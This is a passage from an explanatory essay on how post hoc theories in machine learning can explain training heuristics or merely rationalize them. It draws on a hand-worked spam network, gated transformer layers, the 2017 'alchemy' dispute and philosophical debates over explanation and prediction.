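# When after-the-fact theory explains machine learning heuristics and when it rationalizes them

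## Machine learning methods that worked before anyone could say why

In machine learning, a program learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The field's most successful branch, deep learning, uses neural networks, and researchers found most of the methods for training them by trial and error. A method that people adopt because it works, without an established explanation of why, is a heuristic. Explanations tend to follow, sometimes years later, and one written after the success was known is a post hoc theory. Some post hoc theories identify the real cause of a success and lead researchers to new results, while others fit a story to a result that was already known. The difference matters for alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend, because people rely on them in situations where nobody has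 tested them.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect such a theory to emerge. However, they concede that trial and error still produces most training methods and that theory plays little part in daily work.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A small neural network can sort e-mail into spam and legitimate messages. To keep the arithmetic short, the one described here takes only two inputs per message, the number of links and the number of words in capital letters. A neural network computes its answer by multiplying and adding in stages, called layers. In this network's first layer, each of two units multiplies the inputs by its own numbers, called weights, and adds the products. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. This rule is called ReLU, and without some nonlinear rule like it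 between layers, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. The units' outputs are called activations. A final unit multiplies the two activations by two more weights and adds the results to give a score, where 1 stands for spam and 0 for legitimate. The network has six weights in all, compared with billions in a large language model.

Suppose a spam message has two links and one word in capitals. If the first unit has weights 0.5 and −0.5, its activation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the second has weights 0.2 and 0.1, its activation is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. With final weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the correct score is 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. With squared error, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

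Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The list of these rates is the gradient, and each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far. Both final weights in the example have a rate of −0.7, so raising them helps. With a learning rate of 0.1 each of them rises by 0.07, the score goes from 0.3 to 0.37, and the loss falls to about 0.40. With a learning rate of 3 the same step overshoots: the score jumps to 2.4 and the loss climbs to 1.96. (A real step moves all six weights; the first four stay put here only to shorten the sums.) In symbols, with $\theta$ for all the weights together, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $L$ for the loss, one step is

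$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The computer draws the starting weights at random, which is called random initialization. If both units in the first layer started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same correction at every step and stay identical, so the second would add nothing. Random initialization prevents this, and it also means that two training runs on the same data end with different weights and often slightly different results.

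Suppose the programmer has 1,000 correctly labeled messages, trains the network on 800 and keeps back 200. Training accuracy is the share of the 800 that the trained network sorts correctly, and test accuracy is the share of the 200 it sorts correctly. Test accuracy matters more, because a network with enough weights can fit all 800, odd cases included, and still do badly on the rest. A new method can raise test accuracy either by fitting the training data better or faster, or by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy.

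Recent language models are transformers, a kind of neural network for text and other sequences. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Its attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer mixes into each position some of the numbers from other positions, in proportions that depend on the text. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, much as the spam network processes one message. The transformer finally outputs a probability for every possible next token. Reading the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, changes the activations but not the weights. Yet if the prompt consists of a few labeled e-mails followed by an unlabeled one, a large transformer will often label the last one correctly, so it appears to learn from the examples without a training step.

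### Why the field has so many heuristics

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) used trial and error to test gated versions of the feed-forward layer. The usual layer multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies ReLU or a similar function, and multiplies the result by a second table. The gated layer uses two separate tables to compute two lists of numbers from the input. It passes one list through ReLU or a similar function, then multiplies the lists entry by entry, so that one list can scale the other's entries up or down. Since this takes an extra table, Shazeer shrank all the tables by a third to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same as in the usual layer.

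On held-out text, the usual layer reached a loss of 1.677, and the two best gated versions reached 1.633 and 1.636. In four shorter runs of each design, the gap between them was about 0.05, while repeats of the same design varied by 0.01 or less. Even a gated version with no nonlinear activation function beat the usual layer. These results are good evidence that gating helps, but Shazeer offered no explanation of why, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Developers of open language models still adopted gated layers widely.

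Such methods accumulate easily when they are quick and easy to test. Each of Shazeer's full training runs took 524,288 steps at about 0.15 seconds a step, or about 22 hours on one cluster of chips. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and that few sciences allow such close access to what they study. David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the field's speed to shared data, shared code and open competition, which together let anyone rerun and modify a rival's work almost at once. Training the largest models is expensive, but a modest cluster is enough to test a change like Shazeer's on a smaller model.

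The competitions also determine what counts as success. A benchmark is a public dataset with a task and a scoring rule. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the procedure as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the field's "iron rule", under which a new method is accepted largely for beating the best score so far. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that because the score that measures progress is also the target of further work, methods can keep improving without any theory of the systems they improve. Medicine cannot iterate like this, for practical and ethical reasons.

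A high score is evidence that a method works as a whole, though, and gives little evidence about which part of it is responsible. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe how Melis and colleagues retested a series of published improvements in language modeling that had been attributed to new network designs. They found that the gains came from more careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

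Shazeer published results without explaining them, but most machine learning papers offer an explanation, partly because of peer review. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, report that reviewers often ask for "theoretical justification" even when a paper is purely experimental and its experiments are a contribution in themselves. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a draft needed more equations because equations tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. Lipton and Steinhardt describe the resulting habit, in which authors present speculation as explanation and later papers repeat it as fact.

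The paper that introduced Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, included a theorem that did not explain why the method works in practice. The theorem said that Adam converges when the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Neural network losses are not convex, and the proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam's strong practical results had never depended on it. Papers can easily separate speculation from established explanations. The paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, included a long speculative comparison to sexual reproduction but kept it in a section headed "Motivation". When reviewers expect an explanation whether or not anyone has found one, its presence in a paper is weak evidence that it is correct.

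### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google brought these complaints to NIPS, the field's leading conference. Accepting a prize for lasting influence that he shared with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports his argument that alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi did not want systems that govern healthcare and public debate to rest on that kind of knowledge. One of his examples was batch normalization, a widely used step that rescales activations during training. He and Recht admired its results but said that nobody understood it.

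Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a report for the journal *Science*, distinguished the complaint that researchers don't know why their methods work from the difficulty of replicating published results and the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached a particular conclusion. A result can replicate perfectly even if the people who produced it have no idea why their method works. In a passage of the report that MindBlog (2018) reprinted, François Chollet, then at Google, gave the example of the learning rate, which people set using pet methods without being able to say why one is better than another.

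Rahimi and Recht made their best technical argument a few days after the speech, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent, or a variant such as Adam, can train it. The design and the training method end up fitted to each other, so an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can make the test error worse, and an engineer cannot predict how replacing one part will affect the whole. Rahimi and Recht also acknowledged that a software bug had caused one of the speech's examples of unstable training, though they stood by the others. The bug rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1, which led to divisions by zero.

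Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the speech in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take up a complicated one only after it has proved useful.

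The most important argument in the reply was that demanding theory had set the field back. Neural networks had worked well in many situations, but they came without mathematical guarantees that training would converge, and for more than ten years the field dropped them in favor of methods that had such guarantees. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that they fell somewhere else. That decade is a problem for the view that practice needs theoretical justification, because researchers who held out for theory gave up the better method. LeCun later put the position more carefully in an abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) workshop, saying that trial and error is a legitimate but inefficient way to investigate, and that the task ahead is to find for learning what thermodynamics was for engines.

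In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded much of LeCun's criticism, agreeing that alchemical methods matter because they are fast and fix immediate problems, and that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. Rahimi saw the problem as one of teaching. People who had run thousands of experiments could not pass on the intuitions they had built up, so their results looked like magic to newcomers. Rahimi asked them for experiments and theorems simple enough to communicate. The addendum explained that "rigor" chiefly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and called for more effort on justification without any less invention.

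After that the two sides were close. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist, since physicists have no general exact solution even for three bodies attracting one another. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies much more to theorems than to experiments. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the blog Windows on Theory gave the natural reply to the street light criticism, that someone who wants to map the terrain rather than find keys does well to start where the light is good.

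LeCun is right that the devices came before their theories, but he lists only devices whose theories lasted. A longer list would include alchemy, whose practitioners had useful products and plenty of theory. The products worked even though the theory was false, so a false theory can also fill the gap between practice and explanation.

Six years after Shazeer proposed gated layers, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still described the reasons for their advantage as unclear, and proposed one. It analyzed two-layer networks in a simplified regime where training depends on a single matrix, which records how far a training step on one example shifts the output for another. The matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, governs how many steps gradient descent may need. With $n$ training examples of $d$ input numbers each,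 this ratio grows like $n/d$ for the ordinary network and only like $n/d^2$ for the gated one, so the gated network should train faster. Experiments with larger models, including GPT-2, agreed in one respect: at equal training loss, gating barely changed the gap between training and test loss, which indicates that its benefit is faster fitting.

All this is consistent with what Shazeer measured. But the proof assumes two layers and random inputs, and although Lyu and colleagues also found the better ratio on real data, Shazeer's models were transformers with a dozen layers in each half, trained on text from the web. The condition number may be why gated layers do better in those models. It may also be a fact about a simpler system that happens to agree with Shazeer's results. In that case, offering it as the reason would be a rationalization, an account that would have seemed to fit whether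 or not it was true.

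## What makes an account an explanation or a rationalization

Nobody can tell yet whether the condition number is the reason gated layers do better in transformers. Finding out requires some idea of what that would mean. The philosopher James Woodward's answer suits engineering questions well because it ties explanation to what would happen if someone changed something.

### What would have been different

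Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from a textbook calculation in physics. A long straight wire carries electric charge, spread evenly along its length. The strength of the field around it is

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. The formula gives the field that a physicist measures, and also the field that she would have measured in other circumstances. With twice the charge it would be twice as strong, and at twice the distance half as strong. The law behind the formula even gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. Other things make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. For Woodward, an account explains a result if it answers a range of questions about what would have happened had things been different,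 and he thinks this is enough.

An account can make a result look inevitable and still fail this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

Two things can also go together without one explaining the other. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. Turning the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the barometer reading does not explain the storm. Woodward calls a suitable manipulation of the supposed cause an intervention. It must be entirely responsible for the change in that cause, affect the result only through that cause, if at all, and be uncorrelated with the result's other causes. The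 standard example is a randomized drug trial. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the patients' health does not influence the choice.

An explanation does not have to hold everywhere. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. Within that limit, the rule is still a good explanation of how the spring behaves. Similarly, the scope of an explanation in machine learning is the range of models, data and settings in which it holds.

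### Accounts that would have seemed to fit anyway

Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), retells a story about air force pilots, who tended to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. It looks as though criticism works. But a pilot earns praise after an unusually good flight and criticism after an unusually bad one, and the next flight is likely to be closer to average whatever anyone says. The theory that criticism works fits the record, and it would have fitted just as well if criticism had no effect at all. That makes it a rationalization. (The correct explanation here is statistical, and Douglas uses the case to argue that causal theories of explanation do not cover everything. They do cover most of what an engineer wants to know, which is what to change.)

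Probability theory shows why a fit like this is worth so little. Let $T$ mean that an account is true and $F$ that it seems to fit the known results. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(\text{not } T \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

Suppose an account would seem to fit 95% of the time if true and 90% of the time if false. Someone who gave it a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to only about 51% when it seems to fit. If it would seem to fit only 10% of the time when false, the same fit would justify about 90%. Rationalization is therefore a matter of degree, and it is complete when the two probabilities are equal. Yudkowsky describes this extreme in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." In his example, he strained to explain a puzzling event that had never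 happened.

Philosophers usually define rationalization by the psychology of the person doing it. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the example of Dana, who keeps a $20 bill that a newspaper seller gave her in change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't sell newspapers, and that he sold her wet ones last week. Had she seen someone else get the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether she would have been as confident without these justifications, and whether the justifications would have satisfied her if she had not wanted the money.

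A reader of a machine learning paper can rarely answer questions about its authors' motives. It is more practical to ask whether the authors would have offered the same account if it were false, and whether it would have looked as good. The first of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's questions still helps, because when reviewers expect a theory, authors who lose one explanation have a reason to find another.

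Rationalizing differs from lying, since people who rationalize believe what they say, at least for the moment. It also differs from clearly labeled speculation. Lipton and Steinhardt praise a practical guide to training neural networks whose author warned that its recommendations "should be challenged" and that many of them lacked formal validation, so readers know how much to trust it. An inventor may get the idea for a method from athletes, ant colonies or a dream, and that source becomes a rationalization only when somebody offers it as the reason the method works.

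Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that looking for reasons after the fact is not a fault in itself. How much weight a theory deserves for results its author already knew is a separate question. Douglas defends after-the-fact explanation on the condition that it helps people derive new predictions, which can then show it to be wrong. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this condition because it implies nothing about other animals. Douglas also warns against relying on the feeling of having understood, since hindsight and overconfidence can produce that feeling for a story nobody would have thought of beforehand.

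### Four claims of increasing strength

A hypothetical training trick shows how a true observation can lead to an unsupported explanation. A programmer trains a larger version of the spam network, with 50 units in its first layer. At every fifth training step, she freezes that layer and updates only the final weights. Averaged over many runs, test accuracy rises from 91% to 93%. She theorizes that units gradually become more alike in ordinary training, and that freezing the layer keeps them distinct and so gives the network more to work with. She could mean any of four things by this.

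1. *Possibility*: resting could improve a network by keeping its units distinct.
2. *Presence*: in her network, the units really are more distinct when the first layer rests.
3. *Cause*: making the units more or less distinct would change her network's accuracy, and this is how resting helps.
4. *Cause across a stated scope*: the same is true of, for example, every network of this type that people train on e-mail.

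Suppose she first proves that, in a network with two units and a simplified training rule, resting keeps the units' weights apart. The proof supports only the possibility claim. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) calls a result like this a how-possibly explanation, rather than a how-actually one. Its examples include the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but its proof constructs them by a procedure unlike the training that people use, and early versions needed a number of weights that grew exponentially with the size of the input.

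Next she measures how strongly the units' activations correlate with one another. The average correlation is 0.6 in ordinary training and 0.3 with resting. This is good evidence for the presence claim, and she is likely to believe the whole theory at this point, because copying has gone down and accuracy has gone up. But resting also means that the first layer moves on only four steps out of five, much as if it had a lower learning rate, and that alone might raise the accuracy. The lower correlation would then be like the barometer, a second effect of the same change. Besides, if the correlation had risen to 0.8, she could have argued that resting gives the units time to converge on the most reliable signs of spam. Because she could have explained either result, she learned little about the cause from the one she got.

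*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study the insides of trained language models often claim more than their evidence supports. The paper uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The lowest rung is whether two things go together, the next is whether changing one changes the other, and the highest is whether a change would have altered the outcome in one particular case. Evidence at one rung does not justify a claim at the next.

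Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, they can conclude that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that it computes refusal, since earlier layers might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they have shown that a change there affects refusal on the prompts they tried. This does not show that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would defeat new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

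An explanation can also identify the right cause but apply to very few cases. Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has reached perfect accuracy on its training data. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that researchers had seen it mainly on small sets of algorithmic problems and that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. A correct theory of grokking might therefore apply to hardly any network in use. Jeffares and van der Schaar object to what they call narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which explain one oddity in isolation, and want researchers to use the oddities to test broader theories. They found 149 papers at a single 2024 conference that mentioned grokking or one of two similar puzzles, so the temptation to explain such oddities in isolation is common.

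### How papers claim more than they have shown

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe four patterns in machine learning writing: authors present speculation as explanation, fail to identify which change produced an improvement, use mathematics to impress, and choose words that suggest more than anyone has shown. Lipton and Steinhardt took several examples from their own work.

In a paper about attacks on machine learning systems, Steinhardt wrote that having many dimensions and irrelevant features gives an attacker more room. This is a causal claim, but he had run no experiment to test whether more dimensions make attacks easier. In another paper, he blamed poor estimates of uncertainty on a lack of "coverage", a term he never defined. The two authors explain that Steinhardt's intuitions mattered to the work and that he was reluctant to call a central part of his argument speculative. They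 make a similar complaint about "internal covariate shift", the original explanation of batch normalization.

The second pattern covers both the language models whose gains came from better tuning and the much more famous breakthrough paper on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. That paper introduced several techniques at once without ablations, which are experiments that remove one technique at a time to see which ones matter. Later researchers found that several of the techniques were unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that ablations may not have been worth the wait, because the results were so important and each experiment took so much computation. This is a fair defense of publishing the method early, but it gives no reason to believe the paper's account of which parts made the method work.

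Lipton and Steinhardt call the third pattern "mathiness", a word they take from the economist Paul Romer. Their leading example of a spurious theorem, one that lends authority to a practical result without supporting it, is the Adam paper's theorem about convex losses. Steinhardt admits that one of his own papers did the same thing by discussing "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the proposed algorithm but might have made the work look deep.

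The fourth pattern can introduce a presence claim without any argument. If researchers name part of a network a "thought vector", readers may assume that it contains something like a thought. One group examined a popular benchmark of the type called "reading comprehension" and found that 73% of its questions could each be answered from a single sentence, while only 2% required several. Lipton admits to a milder case, in which he called a model "generative" although it did not meet the term's technical definition.

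Some early readers of the paper objected that looser standards might bring faster progress, just as noisy gradient descent often trains a network faster than exact gradient descent. Lipton and Steinhardt take the point seriously but reply that the remedies usually require a few days of extra experiments and more careful writing. They also suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make predictions or to get a system working.

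### Tests for a proposed cause

The programmer can test whether copying matters if she first defines it as something she can measure, such as correlation between activations. If she had written only that resting makes the units "richer", no experiment could have counted against her explanation, and Steinhardt's "coverage" has the same problem.

She then has to **change the proposed cause alone**. She keeps the rests but adds a term to the loss that pushes the correlation back up to 0.6. If her theory is right, accuracy should fall to 91%. If it stays at 93%, that counts against the theory, but the extra term might also improve accuracy in some other way and hide the drop. That would break Woodward's condition that an intervention work only through the supposed cause.

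To rule this out, she needs a **control**, a comparison that should show no effect if her reading of the experiment is correct. She runs the same term again, but sets it to hold the correlation at 0.3, the level resting had already produced. If accuracy is still 93%, the term itself doesn't affect accuracy, and the first result counts against the theory.

Other controls check whether an apparent finding depends on what the network learned. If researchers find the same "learned structure" in an untrained network, training did not produce it. In work on automatic descriptions of a model's internal features, researchers score a description by how well it predicts when the feature becomes active on new text. Joshi and colleagues report that these scores can be high even for random structure, so a high score alone is poor evidence that the model learned the concept in the description.

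The programmer should also **compare her theory with a specific rival**. Douglas recommends pushing competing explanations to the point where their predictions diverge. The rival here is that resting merely slows the first layer's learning. To test it, she stops the rests and lowers that layer's learning rate by a fifth. Under her theory, this should help only if it also reduces the copying. If accuracy reaches 93% while the correlation stays at 0.6, the slower learning rate is the better explanation, and she would not have found it by measuring the correlation more times.

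Last, she should **test the explanation outside its original setting**. She may have set the learning rate too high for this network, in which case resting won't help a network with a well-chosen rate. Joshi and colleagues cite a case with higher stakes, in which removing part of a model suppressed a behavior on the test prompts, but the finding did not hold for different prompts.

### Hard cases

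A rationalization can turn out to be right. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, holds that a person with the wrong aims is still rationalizing even if the justification turns out to be sound. Something similar is true of theories. If the experiment had gone the other way, and accuracy had fallen to 91% when the copying returned, the programmer's theory would have been true all along, but she would have had almost no reason to believe it before the experiment. The same sentence could be a rationalization in her first paper and a well-supported explanation in her second. The label describes an account together with the evidence for it, so calling a theory a rationalization does not show that it is false. A theory that ran a real risk of failing, and did fail, is an ordinary mistake rather than a rationalization.

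A false account can be useful. A sailor who believes that falling barometers cause storms will stay in harbor on the right days. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge theories largely by their practical value, and by that measure the sailor's theory is a good one. But it is useful only as long as air pressure moves the needle. If someone fixes the needle in place to prevent storms, a crew that trusts the theory will sail into deadly weather. An engineer with a false theory of a training method is in much the same position, because the theory may be useful until she relies on it to decide what to change.

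The remaining case is a model that its authors know to be inexact. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends such models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, an explanation should contain only what makes a difference to the result. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, can leave out whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks. An idealization does no harm if it is false only about things that make no difference, and readers can even learn from it which things those are.

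This is a good defense, but someone has to check whether depth affects why gating helps. The condition number proof assumes a two-layer network, so if depth matters, the proof explains a different network. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, similarly defends methods that approximate a trained model with something simpler in order to interpret its outputs. Oh accepts them as sources of scientific knowledge if their users admit the approximation and test what they infer from it. The testing is important because critics have shown that some popular methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing about a model's behavior.

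Räz also accepts idealized explanations but asks that authors at least label them as idealized. He adds that these labels tend to get lost. The original authors may state that their theorem concerns a simplified network, but later papers often leave this out, and readers then mistake an account of how a method could work for an account of how it does.

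## Whether it matters that the theory came after the result

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. If that is right, post hoc theories in machine learning get less support from the successes they explain, because those successes were already known.

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a theory came after the result it explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such coincidences impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

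### The argument against late theories

The argument that post hoc theories deserve little belief runs as follows.

1. The authors of a post hoc theory knew the result before they proposed the theory.
2. Authors who know a result use it to build their theory.
3. A theory built from a result would have fitted that result whether or not the theory was true.
4. A fit that would have appeared either way is no evidence for the theory.
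5. A post hoc theory has nothing else in its favor.

The philosopher Ronald Giere defended the core of this argument in 1984, arguing that facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting" it. Part of the argument is sound. A post hoc theory is by definition one proposed after the result was known, and by the odds formula in the previous section, a fit that was equally likely whether the theory was true or false does not change the theory's odds. The argument still fails if authors can know a result without using it, if a result can support a theory built from it, or if post hoc theories have other support.

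### Mercury's orbit

The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun drifts slowly over the centuries. Newton's theory accounted for most of the drift, and astronomers had known about the remainder for decades when Einstein finished general relativity in 1915. The new theory gave the right figure for it, and physicists took this as strong confirmation. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that they were right to, because the details of Mercury's orbit played no part in building the theory. He sees no general reason why old evidence should count for less, since the order of discovery may be a historical accident.

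Most philosophers now follow Worrall, who calls evidence use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if the evidence was known first. In this sense, general relativity predicted the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before.

Alan Musgrave objected to this. If two scientists arrived at the same theory, one using a certain set of data and the other without it, the data would support the theory for only one of them, which is absurd. Einstein might also have been thinking about Mercury all along. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* quotes Worrall's answer, which is that it matters whether Einstein *needed* a result about Mercury to settle some part of the theory, not whether he was worrying about Mercury. Whether he needed the result is a fact about the theory and is the same for everyone.

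A rival explanation of the drift shows why it matters whether a theory needed the data. Colin Howson, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, considers a version of Newton's theory in which the sun is slightly flattened, by exactly the amount that produces the observed drift. If the drift had been a little larger, supporters of this version could have assumed a slightly flatter sun. General relativity had no such number to adjust, so a different drift would have counted against it.

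### Theories built from the evidence

A result may support a theory even when the authors used it to build the theory. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of a teacher who averages her students' test scores and concludes that the class average is 1,121. The teacher built this claim entirely from the scores, and they are conclusive evidence for it. Mayo traces the mistake in Giere's argument to an ambiguity. The teacher's method would have produced a claim that fitted the scores *whatever they had been*, but that doesn't mean this particular claim would have fitted them *even if it were false*. The fit would be worthless only in the second case.

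Some theories built from evidence are plainly bad, though. Philip Gosse, a creationist, proposed that God made the earth a few thousand years ago with fossils already in the rocks. His theory fits the fossil record perfectly. Worrall explains what is wrong with it by comparing it with a respectable case from optics. The wave theory of light says that light from a sodium lamp has some wavelength, but doesn't say which. A physicist can find out by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark fringes on a screen. The wavelength is

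$$\lambda = \frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2 + D^2}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the slits, $D$ is the distance to the screen and $X$ is the distance from the central fringe to the next. For somebody who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement settles the wavelength. It gives a doubter no reason to accept the wave theory, because any spacing would have yielded some wavelength or other. In the same way, fossils give a creationist a reason to prefer Gosse's version, and give nobody a reason to become a creationist. Worrall calls this conditional support. The difference between the two cases is that the wave theory had plenty of other evidence behind it.

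A general theory can gain support of its own in two ways. First, it can correctly predict a result that wasn't used to fit it. The physicist can use two slits to fix the wavelength and then predict the pattern from a single slit, and a match would impress a doubter. Similarly, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and when astronomers found Neptune, the success supported Newton's theory as a whole. Second, a result can follow from the theory's central idea with hardly any adjustment. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, which is expected if the planets orbit the sun, because the earth regularly overtakes Mars on the inside. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the center, had to add a second, smaller circle to Mars's path to produce the same effect. Astronomers had watched Mars do this for centuries before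 Copernicus, but Worrall still counts it in Copernicus's favor.

The programmer with the resting layer could easily end up in the creationist's position. Suppose she says that copying between units is harmful only when their correlation is above 0.5. Her measurements of 0.6 without resting and 0.3 with it may support that threshold for someone who already believes that copying can be harmful, but not for anyone else.

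A theory proposed after a result can also have support independent of that result. John Maynard Keynes thought such support was the real reason predictions seem so impressive. People who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, while a theory made up to fit the data may have none. On his view, the credibility comes from that other ground, so a post hoc theory that has one is no less credible.

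### What a correct prediction reveals

So far, it has made no difference when the theory was proposed. The best-known attempt to show that prediction still deserves extra credit is the coin example in Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). A normal-looking coin is tossed 99 times and lands in an apparently random sequence. One person watches, then repeats the sequence and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 outcomes before the first toss, gets the first 99 right, and has heads for the last. Both have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 outcomes support it. Yet the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and near one in the second.

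Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method of prediction, which nobody needs in order to read back a list. Suppose only one person in a trillion can foresee coin tosses. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$, so even after allowing for how rare the ability is, the odds that the second person has it are more than $10^{17}$ to one.

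Maher's historical case is Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged 62 known elements in a table in 1871 and described three missing ones. Chemists doubted him until the first of the three was discovered a few years later, when they became much more confident about the other two. After the second discovery they expected the third, though two more elements added little to the evidence from the original 62. Maher concludes that the successful predictions had changed their minds about Mendeleev's method. However, Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, report that it remains unclear how much the predictions persuaded chemists and how much the table's fit with known facts did.

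Marc Lange replied to Maher in 2001 with a version of the example in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The person who watched the tosses and the person who predicted them then seem about equally believable when they say the next will be tails. Lange infers that prediction itself was not what mattered in Maher's example. He calls a random-looking list an arbitrary conjunction, meaning a string of claims in which confirming some gives no reason to believe the others. Correctly predicting such a list gives everyone reason to think that something hidden connects the claims, whereas anyone can already see the connection in the alternating list. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), rejects Lange's diagnosis and argues that his own account handles both versions of the example.

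Lange's version is closer to how people should read a machine learning paper. The paper states its theory, so readers can judge whether one idea connects the results or whether the authors added a separate clause for each. The harder this is to judge, the more readers learn from a successful prediction.

Maher and Lange both treat prediction as a sign of some other virtue, a view called weak predictivism. Strong predictivism says that prediction is better in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that this gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came into existence. Roger White defended a strong version in 2003 by comparing a theorist to an archer. He argued that a theory's fit with a fact is evidence of the theorist's aim, meaning that her way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones, only if she did not design the theory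 to fit that fact. White thinks that this remains informative even for experts who know all the evidence, because nobody can fully inspect how reliable their methods are. His point is sensible, but it makes prediction valuable as evidence about reliability, which is close to Maher's view.

### Overfitting

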